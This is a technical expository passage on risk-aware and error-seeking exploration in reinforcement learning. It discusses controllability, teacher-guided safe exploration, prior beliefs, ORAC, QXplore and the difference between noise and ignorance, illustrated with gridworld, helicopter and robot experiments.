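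The faster learning is more informative. With α = 0.1, noisy rewards make the estimated value of a move from a slippery square fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A step in the wrong direction loses the agent only 2 points (one for the step away and one for the step back), so a few lucky rewards can make it look like the best move. An agent that stays off the slippery patches rarely has to learn from these noisy rewards.

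Three years earlier, in *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt had found another way that noise harms learning. He used a small grid where each step before the goal gave −12 or +10 with equal chance, which again averages −1. Q-learning relies on the highest entry in the next square, which luck has often inflated. In simulated roulette, Q-learning with one learning-rate schedule still valued every bet at more than $20 after 100,000 trials, although nearly every $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average. To fix this, van Hasselt kept two tables, using one to choose the best next action and the other to supply its value. This produced much better average rewards in the grid.

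Sarsa with ε-greedy usually takes the highest-valued action next, so it probably has much the same bias. Gehring and Precup did not compare their method with one that corrects for noise without avoiding it, so their grid experiment does not show that avoiding noise works better.

### How the agent notices a patch before entering it

The noisy reward comes when the agent leaves a slippery square, whereas the step onto the patch always has a reward of −1. A one-step score still gives a warning before the agent is on the patch, because Sarsa's error for the step onto it includes the value of the agent's next move, from the slippery square. With α = 0.1, a reward 10 points above average raises this value by about 1 point. The next time the agent steps onto the patch, the changed value produces an error even though the step's own reward is the same.

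If the agent always takes the same route across one slippery square, the average absolute error for stepping onto it is about 0.9, ignoring the agent's random moves. At ω = 1, this is enough to decide between two equally short routes. But a detour in a grid adds at least two steps, so the agent will take one only if ω exceeds about 2.3.

The warning also depends on the learning rate, α. If α declined towards zero, the values of the slippery squares would settle, and stepping onto a patch would eventually look perfectly controllable even though the patch was as noisy as before. Once the agent is on the patch, controllability does little to guide it off, because all four moves have an average absolute error of about 5.5.

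Jain and colleagues removed this complication in their follow-up by giving the noisy reward when the agent entered a frozen square. In their grid of four rooms, this reward was between −15 and 15, while entering an ordinary square gave a reward of 0. An agent with no weight on controllability took the shortest route, across the ice. With a weight of 0.05, it went around the ice and its returns varied less. The average reward was again the same for both kinds of square, so this experiment also tested whether the agent avoided noise.

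### States that look alike

In the second test, the agent sees only an observation, and several states produce the same observation. Gehring and Precup included this test because function approximation has a similar effect. The agent can take either of two paths to the goal and loses 1 point per step. The paths are identical except that one contains a state with a unique observation.

If one observation appears both two steps and six steps from the goal, a single entry must represent the values −2 and −6. The recognisable state has its own entries, so the path through it should produce smaller errors.

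The agent has to choose a path before it reaches the recognisable state, so Gehring and Precup added a version of controllability that looks ahead:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(|δ| + C(s, a) − γ₂C(s′, a′))

The second discount factor, γ₂, sets the weight given to later errors. C now estimates the negative of the discounted sum of the present absolute error and all later ones. With γ₂ = 0.5, if the only error has a size of 5.5 and comes two steps later, C is −0.25 × 5.5 = −1.375. In the slippery grid, the same setting would have lowered the score for stepping onto a patch from about −0.9 to below −2.75.

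Law had suggested learning long-term risk in this way, but many small errors on a long path can then add up to more than a single large error on a short path.

Gehring and Precup also used eligibility traces, which record recently used entries so that TD(λ) can spread each error over them. A trace shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, so with γ = 1 and λ = 0.6, an entry from three steps earlier gets 0.6³, or about 22%, of the correction. At λ = 0, only the latest entry changes. Traces help here because a reward can update entries from before a look-alike state without relying entirely on the misleading value that state shares with the states it resembles.

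The agent took the recognisable path more often with λ = 0.6 than with λ = 0, and in both cases controllability made it settle on that path sooner. Gehring and Precup then tested different values of the weight ω with λ = 0.6 and no look-ahead, in a version where the recognisable state came second on its path instead of fourth. A weight of 0.5 helped, but a very large weight slowed learning because the agent explored too little. They tuned the learning rate α separately for each weight, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the slowdown.

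The experiment measured how often the agent took the recognisable path, not how much reward it earned. The test supports the claim that controllability draws an agent towards states it can tell apart, but neither path was dangerous.

### Hovering in the wind

The helicopter simulator is the only one of the three tasks in which a mistake can be disastrous. The agent receives 12 numbers that describe the helicopter's position, velocity, angular velocity and orientation. It sets four controls, each to −0.25, −0.05, 0.05 or 0.25, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible actions. Random winds push the helicopter. At every step, the agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from the hover point. If the helicopter crashes or drifts out of the area, the flight ends with a further penalty, which is larger the earlier this happens.

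Gehring and Precup represented the state with tile coding, which divides the range of each variable into intervals and gives each interval a feature. They used 96 sets of four intervals for each of the 12 variables, or 4,608 features. Each action has its own weights, so the agent has to learn about 1.2 million weights for the action values and the same number for controllability.

Each feature depends on only one variable, so the agent's estimate is a sum of separate contributions from position, velocity and so on. It cannot represent that moving right is good when the helicopter is to the left of its target and bad when the helicopter is to the right. Some TD errors therefore come from the limits of the features and would remain even without wind.

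Gehring and Precup ran each version 50 times. They tuned the learning rate for the agent with ω = 0 and used the same settings for the two agents with positive weights. This should have favoured the baseline, but both positive weights led to much longer flights. The agent with ω = 50 improved fastest at first but ended with a worse policy, which they attribute to the agent being too cautious and exploring too little.

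A likely reason is that the wind never stops causing errors. At ω = 50, if one action's average absolute error is 0.1 larger than another's, the agent treats that action as 5 points worse. This penalty can keep the agent away from poorly learned actions early on, but later it can also rule out a better action because its results vary slightly more.

Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Atari game Q\*bert, although they weighted squared errors, so their weights are not comparable with ω. The average score was 16,881 with no weight on controllability, 17,642 with a weight of 0.05 and 298 with a weight of 0.25. In two other games, MsPacman and Amidar, the best weight was 0.10. A designer would therefore have to search for a suitable weight in each task, and with a real helicopter that search could cause crashes.

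### Why caution sped up learning

Gehring and Precup give two reasons why the helicopter agent did not learn faster by trying unfamiliar actions, even though theoretical results on optimistic exploration suggest that it should. First, one bad action can cause a crash, while staying in the air takes many good ones, so the harm from a risky experiment can far outweigh what the agent learns from it. Second, situations recur because many sequences of actions lead to the same state, so an agent that passes up an unfamiliar action can try it later, when it knows more.

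An agent that survives longer also gets more chances to learn. If it has a 1% chance of crashing at each step, its flights last 100 steps on average. If caution halves that chance, they last 200 steps on average, and 1,000 flights provide about 200,000 steps of experience instead of 100,000. The extra experience can improve its value estimates and make later flights even longer.

Gehring and Precup plotted flight time against the number of flights, so the cautious agents had more experience than the baseline after the same number of flights. This is the right comparison if the main concern is crashed helicopters, but if it is flying time, comparing the agents after the same number of steps would be fairer and would probably show a smaller advantage.

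It is also hard to tell which action caused a crash. The agent may fly perfectly until a single mistake at the end. Or it may destabilise the helicopter, respond as well as possible and still crash, in which case the crash is wrongly attributed to the last action. An agent that keeps to steady flight learns from fewer such misleading experiences.

Some of the early gain at ω = 50 may come from trying many different actions rather than from caution. Here ωβ is 50 × 0.1 = 5, high enough that even a better-than-expected result can make an action less attractive. If controllability starts at zero, the agent therefore tends to move on to an action it has not tried. Early in training, this would look more like a systematic search through the 256 actions than a preference for familiar ones. Repeating the experiment with a low starting value for controllability would show how much this matters.

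The argument for caution also depends on the task. The helicopter starts where it is supposed to stay, so it can do most of its task by keeping to familiar states, but an agent whose goal lies beyond a cliff has to leave them. If an opportunity comes only once, postponing a risky action means losing it. If mistakes do little harm, caution has little benefit and slows the search, as it did in the maze with a very large ω. Surviving longer helps only if the agent learns something new in that time. In Law's cliff worlds, the most cautious agent survived for thousands of steps but kept returning to the same squares.

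### What flight time shows about safety

Longer flights mean fewer crashes per hour in the air, which is a gain in safety. But the average flight time does not show how many flights ended in a crash. Suppose a full flight lasts 6,000 steps and an agent averages 3,000. It may crash halfway through every flight, or crash immediately in half of them and complete the rest. In the second case, it destroys half as many helicopters. Flight time also does not measure how well the agent hovers, so an agent that stays near the edge of the permitted area can fly for as long as one that holds its position exactly.

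*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) reports crashes and reward separately for a similar hovering task. The paper's own method starts from a policy that already flies safely and makes small random changes to its actions. Over 5,000 flights, its total reward was about −76 million. An evolutionary method had the best total, about −71 million, but crashed far more often. With smaller random changes, the paper's method never crashed, but its total fell to about −180 million, so it would have looked poor in a comparison based only on reward.

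The same tests show how long an agent may need to learn what is dangerous. A competing method that had to learn a risk function during training crashed considerably less only after about 3,000 flights. In a business simulation, it went bankrupt too rarely to learn the function. Controllability may provide a warning sooner, because the agent updates it at every step and a violent wobble can produce a large error without a crash. But the agent still has to learn controllability during flight, so the measure offers little protection on the first flight. That flight matters most to someone with a single real helicopter, and improvement over many flights is little evidence that the first will be safe.

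### Lowering the weight over time

Gehring and Precup proposed, but did not test, starting with a high weight and lowering it slowly to avoid the poor final policy at ω = 50. The agent would first learn to stay in the air, then try less predictable actions that might be better.

The schedule would only postpone some of the danger. While ω is high, the agent gets little experience of the actions it avoids, so it may still have poor estimates of them when ω falls. It would at least have learned to fly steadily by then, which might help it recover from a bad choice. Lowering ω before the agent has learned to recover brings the crashes back, while lowering it too slowly keeps the policy overly cautious for most of training.

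A schedule based only on time could also make the agent less cautious at the wrong moment, such as when the wind changes and its old estimates become unreliable. One alternative would be to lower ω only while flights remain long and raise it again after a crash or a run of large errors.

Gehring and Precup recommend lowering ω, particularly when an application is not safety-critical. This leaves open what to do with a real helicopter, where a designer might have to keep ω high and accept the worse policy.

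Jain and colleagues suggested the opposite schedule in 2018 but did not test it either. Their weight would start at zero so that the agent could explore freely, then rise to keep it away from unsafe states. This makes sense in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and the aim is a cautious policy for later use. On a real machine, it would have the same fault as Mihatsch and Neuneier's plan to raise κ late in training.

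## Avoiding danger before it has been met, 2015 to 2026

However a designer weights controllability, it can help the agent avoid a danger only after that danger has produced errors. In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández made this their main objection to both Law's method and Gehring and Precup's. Most later methods address this limitation by giving the agent some knowledge of the danger in advance.

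### Where the survey places the two methods

The survey divides safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent tries to maximise and methods that change only how it explores. The first group includes Heger's worst-case rule, Mihatsch and Neuneier's weighting of errors, and Geibel's probability of death. It also includes constrained methods, which maximise return while keeping another quantity, such as expected damage, within a limit. Most methods in the second group rely on outside knowledge. The rest use risk-directed exploration, for which the survey lists only Law's thesis and Gehring and Precup's paper.

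García and Fernández note that controllability would belong with the constrained methods if the designer required it to stay above a limit. When it is used as a bonus instead, it only makes some actions less attractive. With ω = 1, an agent will still take an action with a controllability of −50 if its value is more than 50 points higher than that of a perfectly controllable alternative. A rule that controllability must stay above −20 would exclude that action whatever its value.

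In their survey, García and Fernández say that both methods detect long-term risk once the agent has learned the risk function. That description fits Geibel's probability of death better than either one-step score. They suggest removing Geibel's measure from the objective and using it only to direct exploration. Comparing the two versions would show what an agent gains or loses when risk affects its exploration but not its goal.

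### The first visit

Under both scores, an untried action looks safe if its risk starts at zero. An agent that stores its estimates separately for each square may therefore fall from nine squares along an edge and still have a 25% chance of stepping off the tenth the first time it chooses an action there.

Shared features could help an agent learn from its first fall to avoid the other nine squares, but they cannot prevent that first fall. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that an agent without prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable.

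One try may not reveal that an action is dangerous. If the action is fatal 1% of the time, an agent has a 37% chance of surviving its first 100 tries, and its records then show no danger. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, the agent would need about 300 tries without an accident. An action with a risk of exactly 1% would cause three deaths on average in that many tries.

Law's results when the agent was given a model do not answer the objection, because that model already contained every cliff. When her Sarsa agent had to learn the model, it lost its advantage beside the near cliff.

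The helicopter result is a better answer because the agent can detect danger from a wobble before it crashes. This works only if the danger has harmless early signs. A cliff has none, since the ground one step from the edge can be as steady as the ground ten steps away.

### Asking a teacher

García and Fernández recommend adding a teacher that can act for the agent. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller and doesn't have to be an expert. The difficulty is deciding when to call on it. In a method Clouse proposed in 1997, the agent asks for help when the highest and lowest action values in a state are close together. It therefore asks in a new square, where every value is zero and both risk scores fail. It also asks in familiar squares where all the actions are equally good.

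Rosenstein and Barto instead blended the two choices:

action = k × agent's action + (1 − k) × teacher's action

The teacher has full control when k = 0, and the agent has full control when k = 1. Blending their actions suits quantities such as steering angles, but the result can be worse than either action alone. If the teacher would steer 30 degrees left of a tree and the agent 30 degrees right, the vehicle hits the tree when k = 0.5.

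García and Fernández's own method calls a teacher whenever the agent is in an unfamiliar state. The teacher is a controller that is safe but not very good. The agent first copies it, storing examples of states and the actions the teacher took. It treats a new state as known if the nearest stored state is within a distance θ. In a known state, the agent repeats the stored action with a small random change, with standard deviation σ. In an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the agent returns to a known one. The method therefore treats an edge square that the agent has never visited as dangerous by default, provided that the square is more than θ from every stored state.

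*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* reports that an agent trying to copy a helicopter controller crashed continually, even though it stored all 600,000 examples from 100 flights. Small differences from the controller added up and carried the helicopter into states with no similar stored example. The agent copied the controller properly, with fewer than 50,000 examples, when the controller flew the helicopter in unknown states and the agent added examples only there.

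The size of the random changes, σ, then sets the balance between safety and improvement. In a car-parking task with 500 attempts, σ = 0.0009 caused no collisions but improved little on the controller. Raising σ to 0.09 gave the highest total reward but caused an average of 78.8 collisions, or about one in every six attempts, even though the method started from a safe policy. Raising it further to 0.9 caused more collisions and reduced the reward.

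The early attempts could also be the most dangerous. When an agent with a high σ learned to balance a pole on a cart, 126 of its 243 failures came in the first 4,000 of 12,000 attempts. Some of the states it had copied from the controller were close to failure, so even small changes could tip the pole too far. The agent moved away from those states as it learned to keep the pole upright.

The method assumes that the designer has a safe controller and that conditions will stay much the same. When the noise in the car's controls tripled after the copying stage, the car collided repeatedly even with σ = 0. The method also assumes that nearby states call for similar actions. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, object that nearby states may not be equally safe. At the edge of a cliff, for example, one step can separate firm ground from a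 fall.

García and Fernández also suggest calling the teacher when a risk score crosses a threshold w. They write the condition for controllability as C(s, a) ≥ w, but controllability is lowest where the errors are largest, so the inequality should be reversed. With that correction, the teacher would cover unfamiliar states while the risk score covered dangers the agent had already learned. They described this combination as an open problem in 2015.

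### Prior beliefs about slipping

Mitta and colleagues use a sensor and a set of beliefs instead of a teacher. In their main test, the agent can tell which squares within two steps are unsafe, but it has to learn how reliably its moves work. It starts with a Dirichlet prior, which is a set of imaginary counts for the possible outcomes of each move. Each time an outcome occurs, the agent adds 1 to its count. The agent estimates the probability of an outcome by dividing its count by the total for that move.

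The agent uses these probabilities to estimate ρ̂, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps if it acts as safely as it can after the present move. It then adds a margin for its own ignorance:

Φ = ρ̂ + √(V × L/(1 − L))

V is the approximate variance of the agent's belief about the risk, and L is the confidence it requires. At L = 0.9, the margin is three standard deviations. The agent considers only actions whose Φ is at most a limit, Φmax, and chooses among them by softmax on the ordinary action values. If no action qualifies, it takes the action with the lowest ρ̂. Unlike Law's score, this rule does not let a high action value make up for too much risk while a safer option is available.

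In the test, the agent must cross a slippery bridge. It can move in four directions or stay put. Its chosen action works 96% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips into one of the other four outcomes. Mitta and colleagues compared three sets of starting counts. The table shows what each set implies for an agent with one unsafe square next to it, looking one step ahead with L = 0.9.

| Count for the intended outcome | Count for each other outcome | Estimated chance that a move works | ρ̂ for moving away from the danger | Φ for the same move |
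|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 69% |
| 12 | 1 | 75% | 6.25% | 24% |
| 96 | 1 | 96% | 1% | 4% |

With a limit of 33%, the second and third agents can safely move away. The first agent can see the unsafe square but does not know which action leads there. It assigns every action the same risk, so no action meets the limit and it chooses at random. It has a 20% chance of choosing the move into the unsafe square, the same as an agent with no risk score. To protect an agent on its first visit, the method therefore needs useful beliefs about what its actions do as well as a sensor.

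After one harmless try, the first agent lowers its estimate of that action's risk from 20% to about 17%, so it tends to repeat the action and learns nothing about the others. Mitta and colleagues found an agent that chose to stay put the first time it reached a certain square, and from then on always stayed there until it slipped off.

The next table gives their results for the bridge, averaged over ten runs. Episodes that ran out of time count as neither crossings nor failures.

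| Starting belief | Φmax | Episodes | Crossings | Entries into unsafe states | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 10.8% |
| Equal counts | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 27.9% |
| 12 to 1 | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 6.4% |
| 12 to 1 | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 96 to 1 | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 2.9% |
| 96 to 1 | 0.3% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 0.2% |
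| Q-learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 66.0% |

For an agent with equal counts, a stricter limit made the results worse, because no action near danger could meet it. At a limit of 1%, the agent with the 12-to-1 belief failed less often than the one with accurate beliefs. Its overestimate of the chance of slipping probably made it more careful. The same overestimate did not help when the agent could also move diagonally, and the agent crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and failed 14.5 times.

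The Q-learning agent had neither the sensor nor the prior beliefs, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the new rule from that of the extra knowledge. Law's score could use the same knowledge if her model started with the 12-to-1 counts and assigned a penalty to every unsafe square in view. Stepping off would then look risky before the first fall. Testing the two rules with identical starting knowledge would be much more informative.

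A second test used the game Pacman, in which a ghost chases the agent through a maze. Here the agent started with equal counts. Each run stopped once the agent had won more than 75% of its games overall, so the stopping rule fixed its losses at about 25%. The agent reached that level after 311 games, with 77 losses, when it looked two steps ahead, and after 275 games, with 68 losses, when it looked three steps ahead. The Q-learning agent never won in 1,500 games.

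### A guide from a controlled environment

The agent can also make its first mistakes in a controlled environment that allows unsafe actions. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) trained a policy called the guide in such an environment. The guide receives a cost for each unsafe event and is trained without information about the task it will later support. Its only reward is for moving as far as possible at each step, which encourages it to explore more of the environment.

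A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. Its aim is to maximise return while keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a limit d. The student acts first, and the guide takes over for the rest of the episode after the first unsafe event. The student also learns to imitate the guide, through an addition to its reward:

r + β log(probability that the guide would take the same action)

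The weight β rises when the student's expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. At β = 2, an action the guide would take 1% of the time earns about 7.8 points less than one it would take half the time. While β is positive, the student's reward depends on the guide as well as the task, whereas Law's method and Gehring and Precup's method both kept their scores out of the reward.

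Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting obstacles. The limits were 5, 8 and 25 unsafe events per episode of up to 1,000 steps. Over ten runs in each of three environments, the method kept the average number of unsafe events within the limit throughout training. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early on, and in the hardest environment they never became safe. Starting from a pre-trained policy did not solve the problem either, because the agent adapted poorly to the new reward.

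Only one competing method also stayed safe throughout, and it relied on an expert that had already learned the actual task. The student's guide knew only how to avoid danger, but the student soon performed about as well. The student also learned to act safely on its own, unlike the competing method's agent.

These limits would be far too loose for a robot beside a cliff, because the guide takes control only after something unsafe has happened and could not undo a fall. Yang and colleagues also tried using the guide for most of the early training and phasing it out gradually. That schedule would protect the robot better at the start of training, but it failed to keep the robot within the cost limit in the two harder environments.

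A guide that is safe in the controlled environment is provably safe in the real one if the same actions are available in both, the cost limit in training is no higher than the real one, and the description of the state preserves the expected cost of every action. The guide's expected cost is then the same in both environments, so it stays within the real limit. The guarantee no longer holds if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

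In the doctoral thesis *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang (2023) notes that many real problems have no sufficiently accurate simulator. For these, the designer would need a laboratory where mistakes do little damage. The results also leave out the guide's own training, although one guide can serve many students.

### Too cautious to find the safe path

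*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that missed a safer path because it was too cautious to look for one, a problem that more prior knowledge does not solve. In the paper's maze, the short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long path always has a cost of 4, and the cost limit is 5. If the guard is there 15% of the time, the short path's average cost is 4.7, which is below the limit, so an agent that considers only the average takes it. A risk-averse agent that considers the worst 5% of cases should take the long path.

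That agent used an existing method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, and found the long path in only six of ten runs. In the other four, it got stuck and took neither path because, according to the paper, it overestimated the long path's cost.

The proposed remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), gives uncertain actions the benefit of the doubt. The agent trains several estimators of reward and cost and measures how much they disagree. For exploration, it uses

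optimistic reward = average estimate + βR × standard deviation

optimistic cost = average estimate − βC × standard deviation

In the maze, βR was 3 and βC was 2. Suppose two estimators put an action's cost at 4 and 8. The average is 6, which is above the limit of 5, but the standard deviation is 2. Subtracting two standard deviations gives an optimistic cost of 2, so the agent can try the action. If the cost really is 4, the estimates should move closer together and the action will remain acceptable.

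The agent shifts its next action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost. It gives cost more weight when the optimistic cost is above the limit and less when it is below. For example, if the normal weight is 2 and the limit is 5, an optimistic cost of 4 lowers the weight to 1, while a cost of 7 raises it to 4. As in risk-directed exploration, this adjustment affects only which actions the agent tries, and the agent updates its estimates of reward and cost as usual.

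ORAC found the long path in all ten runs. When the guard was there only 10% of the time, ORAC succeeded in eight runs and the older method in three. The maze did include a small extra reward in one corner, because in early experiments the agents got stuck there without exploring the long path enough.

ORAC's gains were less consistent elsewhere. In a robot task with moving obstacles and a cost limit of 10, the average cost in the worst half of episodes was 9.6 with ORAC and 11.9 with the older method, for about the same reward. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes, both methods exceeded it, with average costs of 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for the older method, though ORAC earned slightly more reward. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC earned more reward while keeping its worst-case cost within the limit.

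ORAC needs no teacher, map or safe starting policy, but it needs a separate cost signal and hundreds of thousands of practice steps in the maze. It also makes the first encounter with danger more likely. If the estimators' predictions differ for an untried step beside a cliff, the agent may take it because it could turn out to be safe. García and Fernández had warned that optimism about unknown states can be unsafe, since what is unknown is often dangerous. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the method does not guarantee safe exploration. Its main results measure the learned policies and do not include the damage agents did during training.

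The papers on the prior beliefs, the guide and ORAC do not compare their methods with Law's score or with controllability. They therefore do not directly replicate either original method, and their better results do not show how the older scores would perform with the same prior knowledge.

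## Seeking prediction error and separating noise from ignorance, 2018 to 2026

Gehring and Precup had noted that a designer could reward large TD errors instead of penalising them. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning later did so because their agents often never came across a reward and so learned nothing. Crashes mattered little to these researchers, since the agents practised in simulators and video games and could simply restart.

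A common remedy was to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. In random network distillation (RND), for example, one neural network has fixed random weights and a second learns to predict its outputs. The second network predicts badly in states unlike those it has trained on, so its error can serve as a novelty bonus. This works well in a maze, where the agent has to visit new places to find the exit.

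Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, argued that novelty helps less in two kinds of task. In one, the goal changes between episodes, such as when a robot arm must push an object to a different target each time. An agent seeking novelty can keep moving the arm to new positions without discovering that the target matters. In the other, the agent has settled on a mediocre behaviour and must accept losses for a while to find a better one. They used the TD error instead because the rewards in both kinds of task contain clues that a novelty bonus ignores.

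### A second value function for errors

Their method, QXplore, trains two value functions side by side. The first, Q, learns ordinary action values. The second, Qₓ, gets the size of Q's TD error as its reward:

rₓ = |r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)|

The usual Q-learning update trains Qₓ toward the target rₓ + γ maxᵦ Qₓ(s′, b). The error-based bonuses of the 1990s covered only one step ahead, but Qₓ adds up the discounted errors along a whole route. If γ is 0.99 and the only error on a route is 10, twenty steps ahead, Qₓ for the first step is 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2. The look-ahead version of controllability estimates the same kind of sum with a minus sign, but for the agent's own policy instead of the most error-prone one.

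Each function controls an agent in its own copy of the environment, and both learn from shared experience. Three quarters of each function's training batch comes from its own agent and a quarter from the other. After training, the designer uses only Q. Q's reward never includes the errors, so QXplore keeps the separation Law wanted, although its aim is the opposite of hers.

If Q were a table initialized to zero, it would produce no TD errors until one of the agents found a reward, and Qₓ would have nothing to learn from. Neural networks, however, do not reliably output zero outside their training data. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained small networks to output zero on two separate intervals, the outputs drifted away from zero between and beyond them. Q therefore makes errors in unfamiliar states even before a reward is found, and QXplore falls back on a form of novelty-seeking.

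The experiments compared QXplore with RND and ε-greedy on five simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. In SparseHalfCheetah, a running robot gets no reward until it has moved 5 units forward, which takes several hundred steps. QXplore did about as well as RND on this task and much better on three robot-arm tasks. RND beat random behaviour on only the easiest of those three.

The fifth task, LocalMaxEscape, gives the running robot 0 points per step near its starting point, −1 per step when it is more than 1 unit away, and 100 per step once it has moved 5 units forward. QXplore again did much better than RND, because the penalties raised the TD error and drew the agent outwards. QXplore also matched the other methods on the Atari games Pong and Gravitar and did modestly better on a third, Venture.

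Simmons-Edler and colleagues also listed how many episodes QXplore and three earlier exploration methods needed to reach a given average reward on SparseHalfCheetah.

| Average reward | QXplore | VIME | EX2 | EMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 4,740 | 2,580 |
| 100 | 3,400 | Not reached | 6,180 | 4,520 |
| 200 | 4,000 | Not reached | Not reached | 8,440 |
| 300 | 10,000 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

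QXplore was the fastest to reach every level except the first, which EMI reached sooner. The comparison is rough because the figures for the earlier methods come from other papers and those methods used a different underlying learning algorithm.

Tests with altered versions of QXplore on the same task give better evidence that the TD error itself matters. The agent never found the reward when Qₓ was trained to maximize the error in predicting only the immediate reward. When Qₓ was trained to maximize RND's novelty error instead, the agent found the reward too rarely for Q to learn the task.

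### Why penalties attract the agent

The attraction to penalties that helped in LocalMaxEscape would make an agent fall repeatedly beside a cliff. Suppose stepping off gives −100, the estimated value of that action starts at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The first fall produces an error of 100, and each later error is 90% of the one before. An agent that always chose the action with the largest error would fall 22 times before it preferred another action with an error of 10.

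Simmons-Edler and colleagues also tried using the signed error, so that better-than-expected results gave Qₓ a positive reward and worse-than-expected ones a negative reward. The first fall would then count as −100. This version solved SparseHalfCheetah but performed much worse than the original, probably because the network's useful errors in unfamiliar states can have either sign. The signed error would also stop discouraging falls once Q correctly predicted −100 for them, because the error would then be zero and only Q would still reflect the danger.

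The QXplore paper describes Gehring and Precup's method as restricting exploration to states that the value function predicts well. It calls this kind of exploration "safe" and acknowledges that QXplore's may be "risky". Where failures have real consequences, it recommends constraining the agent's actions or using signed errors. It also says QXplore is likely to explore inefficiently when a task has many large penalties unrelated to the location of the rewards.

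### The largest error in an episode

Adding up absolute errors also has the drawback of favouring long episodes. Suppose reaching the goal would produce an error of 10 and end the episode, while wandering would produce an error of 0.5 at each of 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted errors from wandering add up to about 20, so the agent avoids the goal.

Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, replaced the sum with the largest single error still to come. Their second network learns an estimate M(s, a) with the target

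max[|δ|, γ maxᵦ M(s′, b)]

The goal is now worth 10 and the wandering only 0.5. To choose an action, the agent combines this estimate with the ordinary action value:

(1 − λ)Q(s, a) + λM(s, a)

Their tuned value of λ was about 0.35, which gives the same choices as Q + 0.54M. This is Gehring and Precup's rule with the sign of the error term reversed and with errors counted further into the future. Because Q changes during training, the second network also receives Q's outputs for a small set of states, which indicate how far Q's training has progressed.

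Griesbach and D'Eramo tested the method on driving a weak car up a hill, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Over 50 runs of each task, it outperformed ε-greedy during training, with the largest gain on the spacecraft task. They tuned both methods but tried 200 combinations of settings for their own, which has more to tune, and 100 for ε-greedy.

Griesbach and D'Eramo also flattened the ground in the landing task. In the original version, the terrain around the landing zone is random and the agent cannot see it, so touchdown would keep producing prediction errors however much the agent learned. They state that their method does not yet work in most environments with randomness.

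A year later, Griesbach and D'Eramo adapted the idea to continuous actions in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025). They tested it on eight tasks, each with three versions of the reward, and ran every version 20 times. The method made little difference when the reward guided the agent at every step. It helped somewhat when only the goal gave a reward, and most when every action was also penalized.

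In that last version, doing nothing is always a local optimum. The standard algorithm Soft Actor-Critic never reached the goal in the pendulum task, but the error-seeking version learned to reach it. An agent that preferred small errors would have even more reason to stay still, because doing nothing has a very predictable result.

Seeking the largest error instead of the sum of errors made results worse in the pendulum task, and in the sparse-reward tasks when the base algorithm was TD3. Results on the hopping-robot task did not improve. Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge that random rewards remained a problem.

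### The same error behind two doors

Suppose an agent can stand still for a reward of 0 or open one of two doors, and each choice ends the episode. Behind the left door, a slot machine gives +10 or −10 with equal chance. The agent has played it thousands of times, and its estimated value for that door matches the true value, 0. The right door always gives +10, but the agent has just opened it for the first time, and its estimated value for that door was also 0 beforehand. Both doors therefore produce an absolute TD error of 10.

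| | Slot machine | New door |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute TD error now | 10 | 10 |
| Absolute TD error after 50 more tries, α = 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Agent that seeks errors | Keeps playing for nothing | Returns and learns the value |
| Agent that avoids errors | Stays away and loses nothing | May never return |

An agent that chose actions by prediction error alone would soon leave the new door for the slot machine, because the error at the new door shrinks with each visit. The 2024 rule also includes the action value, so an agent using it would eventually settle on the new door. But at λ = 0.35, that agent would prefer the slot machine, whose average reward is zero, to any certain reward below about 5.4.

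Avoiding errors works badly at the new door if the weight on errors, ω, is high. With the same learning rates as before and ω = 20, the penalty for the error outweighs the rise in the action value, so the agent stands still from then on, apart from any random steps.

The prediction error is the same in both cases, so changing its sign or weight cannot fix both. The agent needs a second measurement to tell noise from ignorance.

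### Disagreement between networks

One such measurement comes from training several networks for the same task. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, started K networks with different random weights and trained them on different random selections of the agent's experience. For each recorded step, they calculated every network's TD error and took the standard deviation:

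σ = √[Σ(δₖ − δ̄)² / (K − 1)], summed over the K networks

Here δₖ is the error of network k, and δ̄ is the average error. Suppose three networks value the slot machine at −0.1, 0 and 0.1. When it pays +10, their errors are 10.1, 10 and 9.9, so σ is only 0.1. If they value the new door at 0, 1 and 3, and it also gives +10, their errors are 10, 9 and 7, so σ is about 1.5. The reward on a recorded step is the same for all the networks, so its randomness cancels out of σ.

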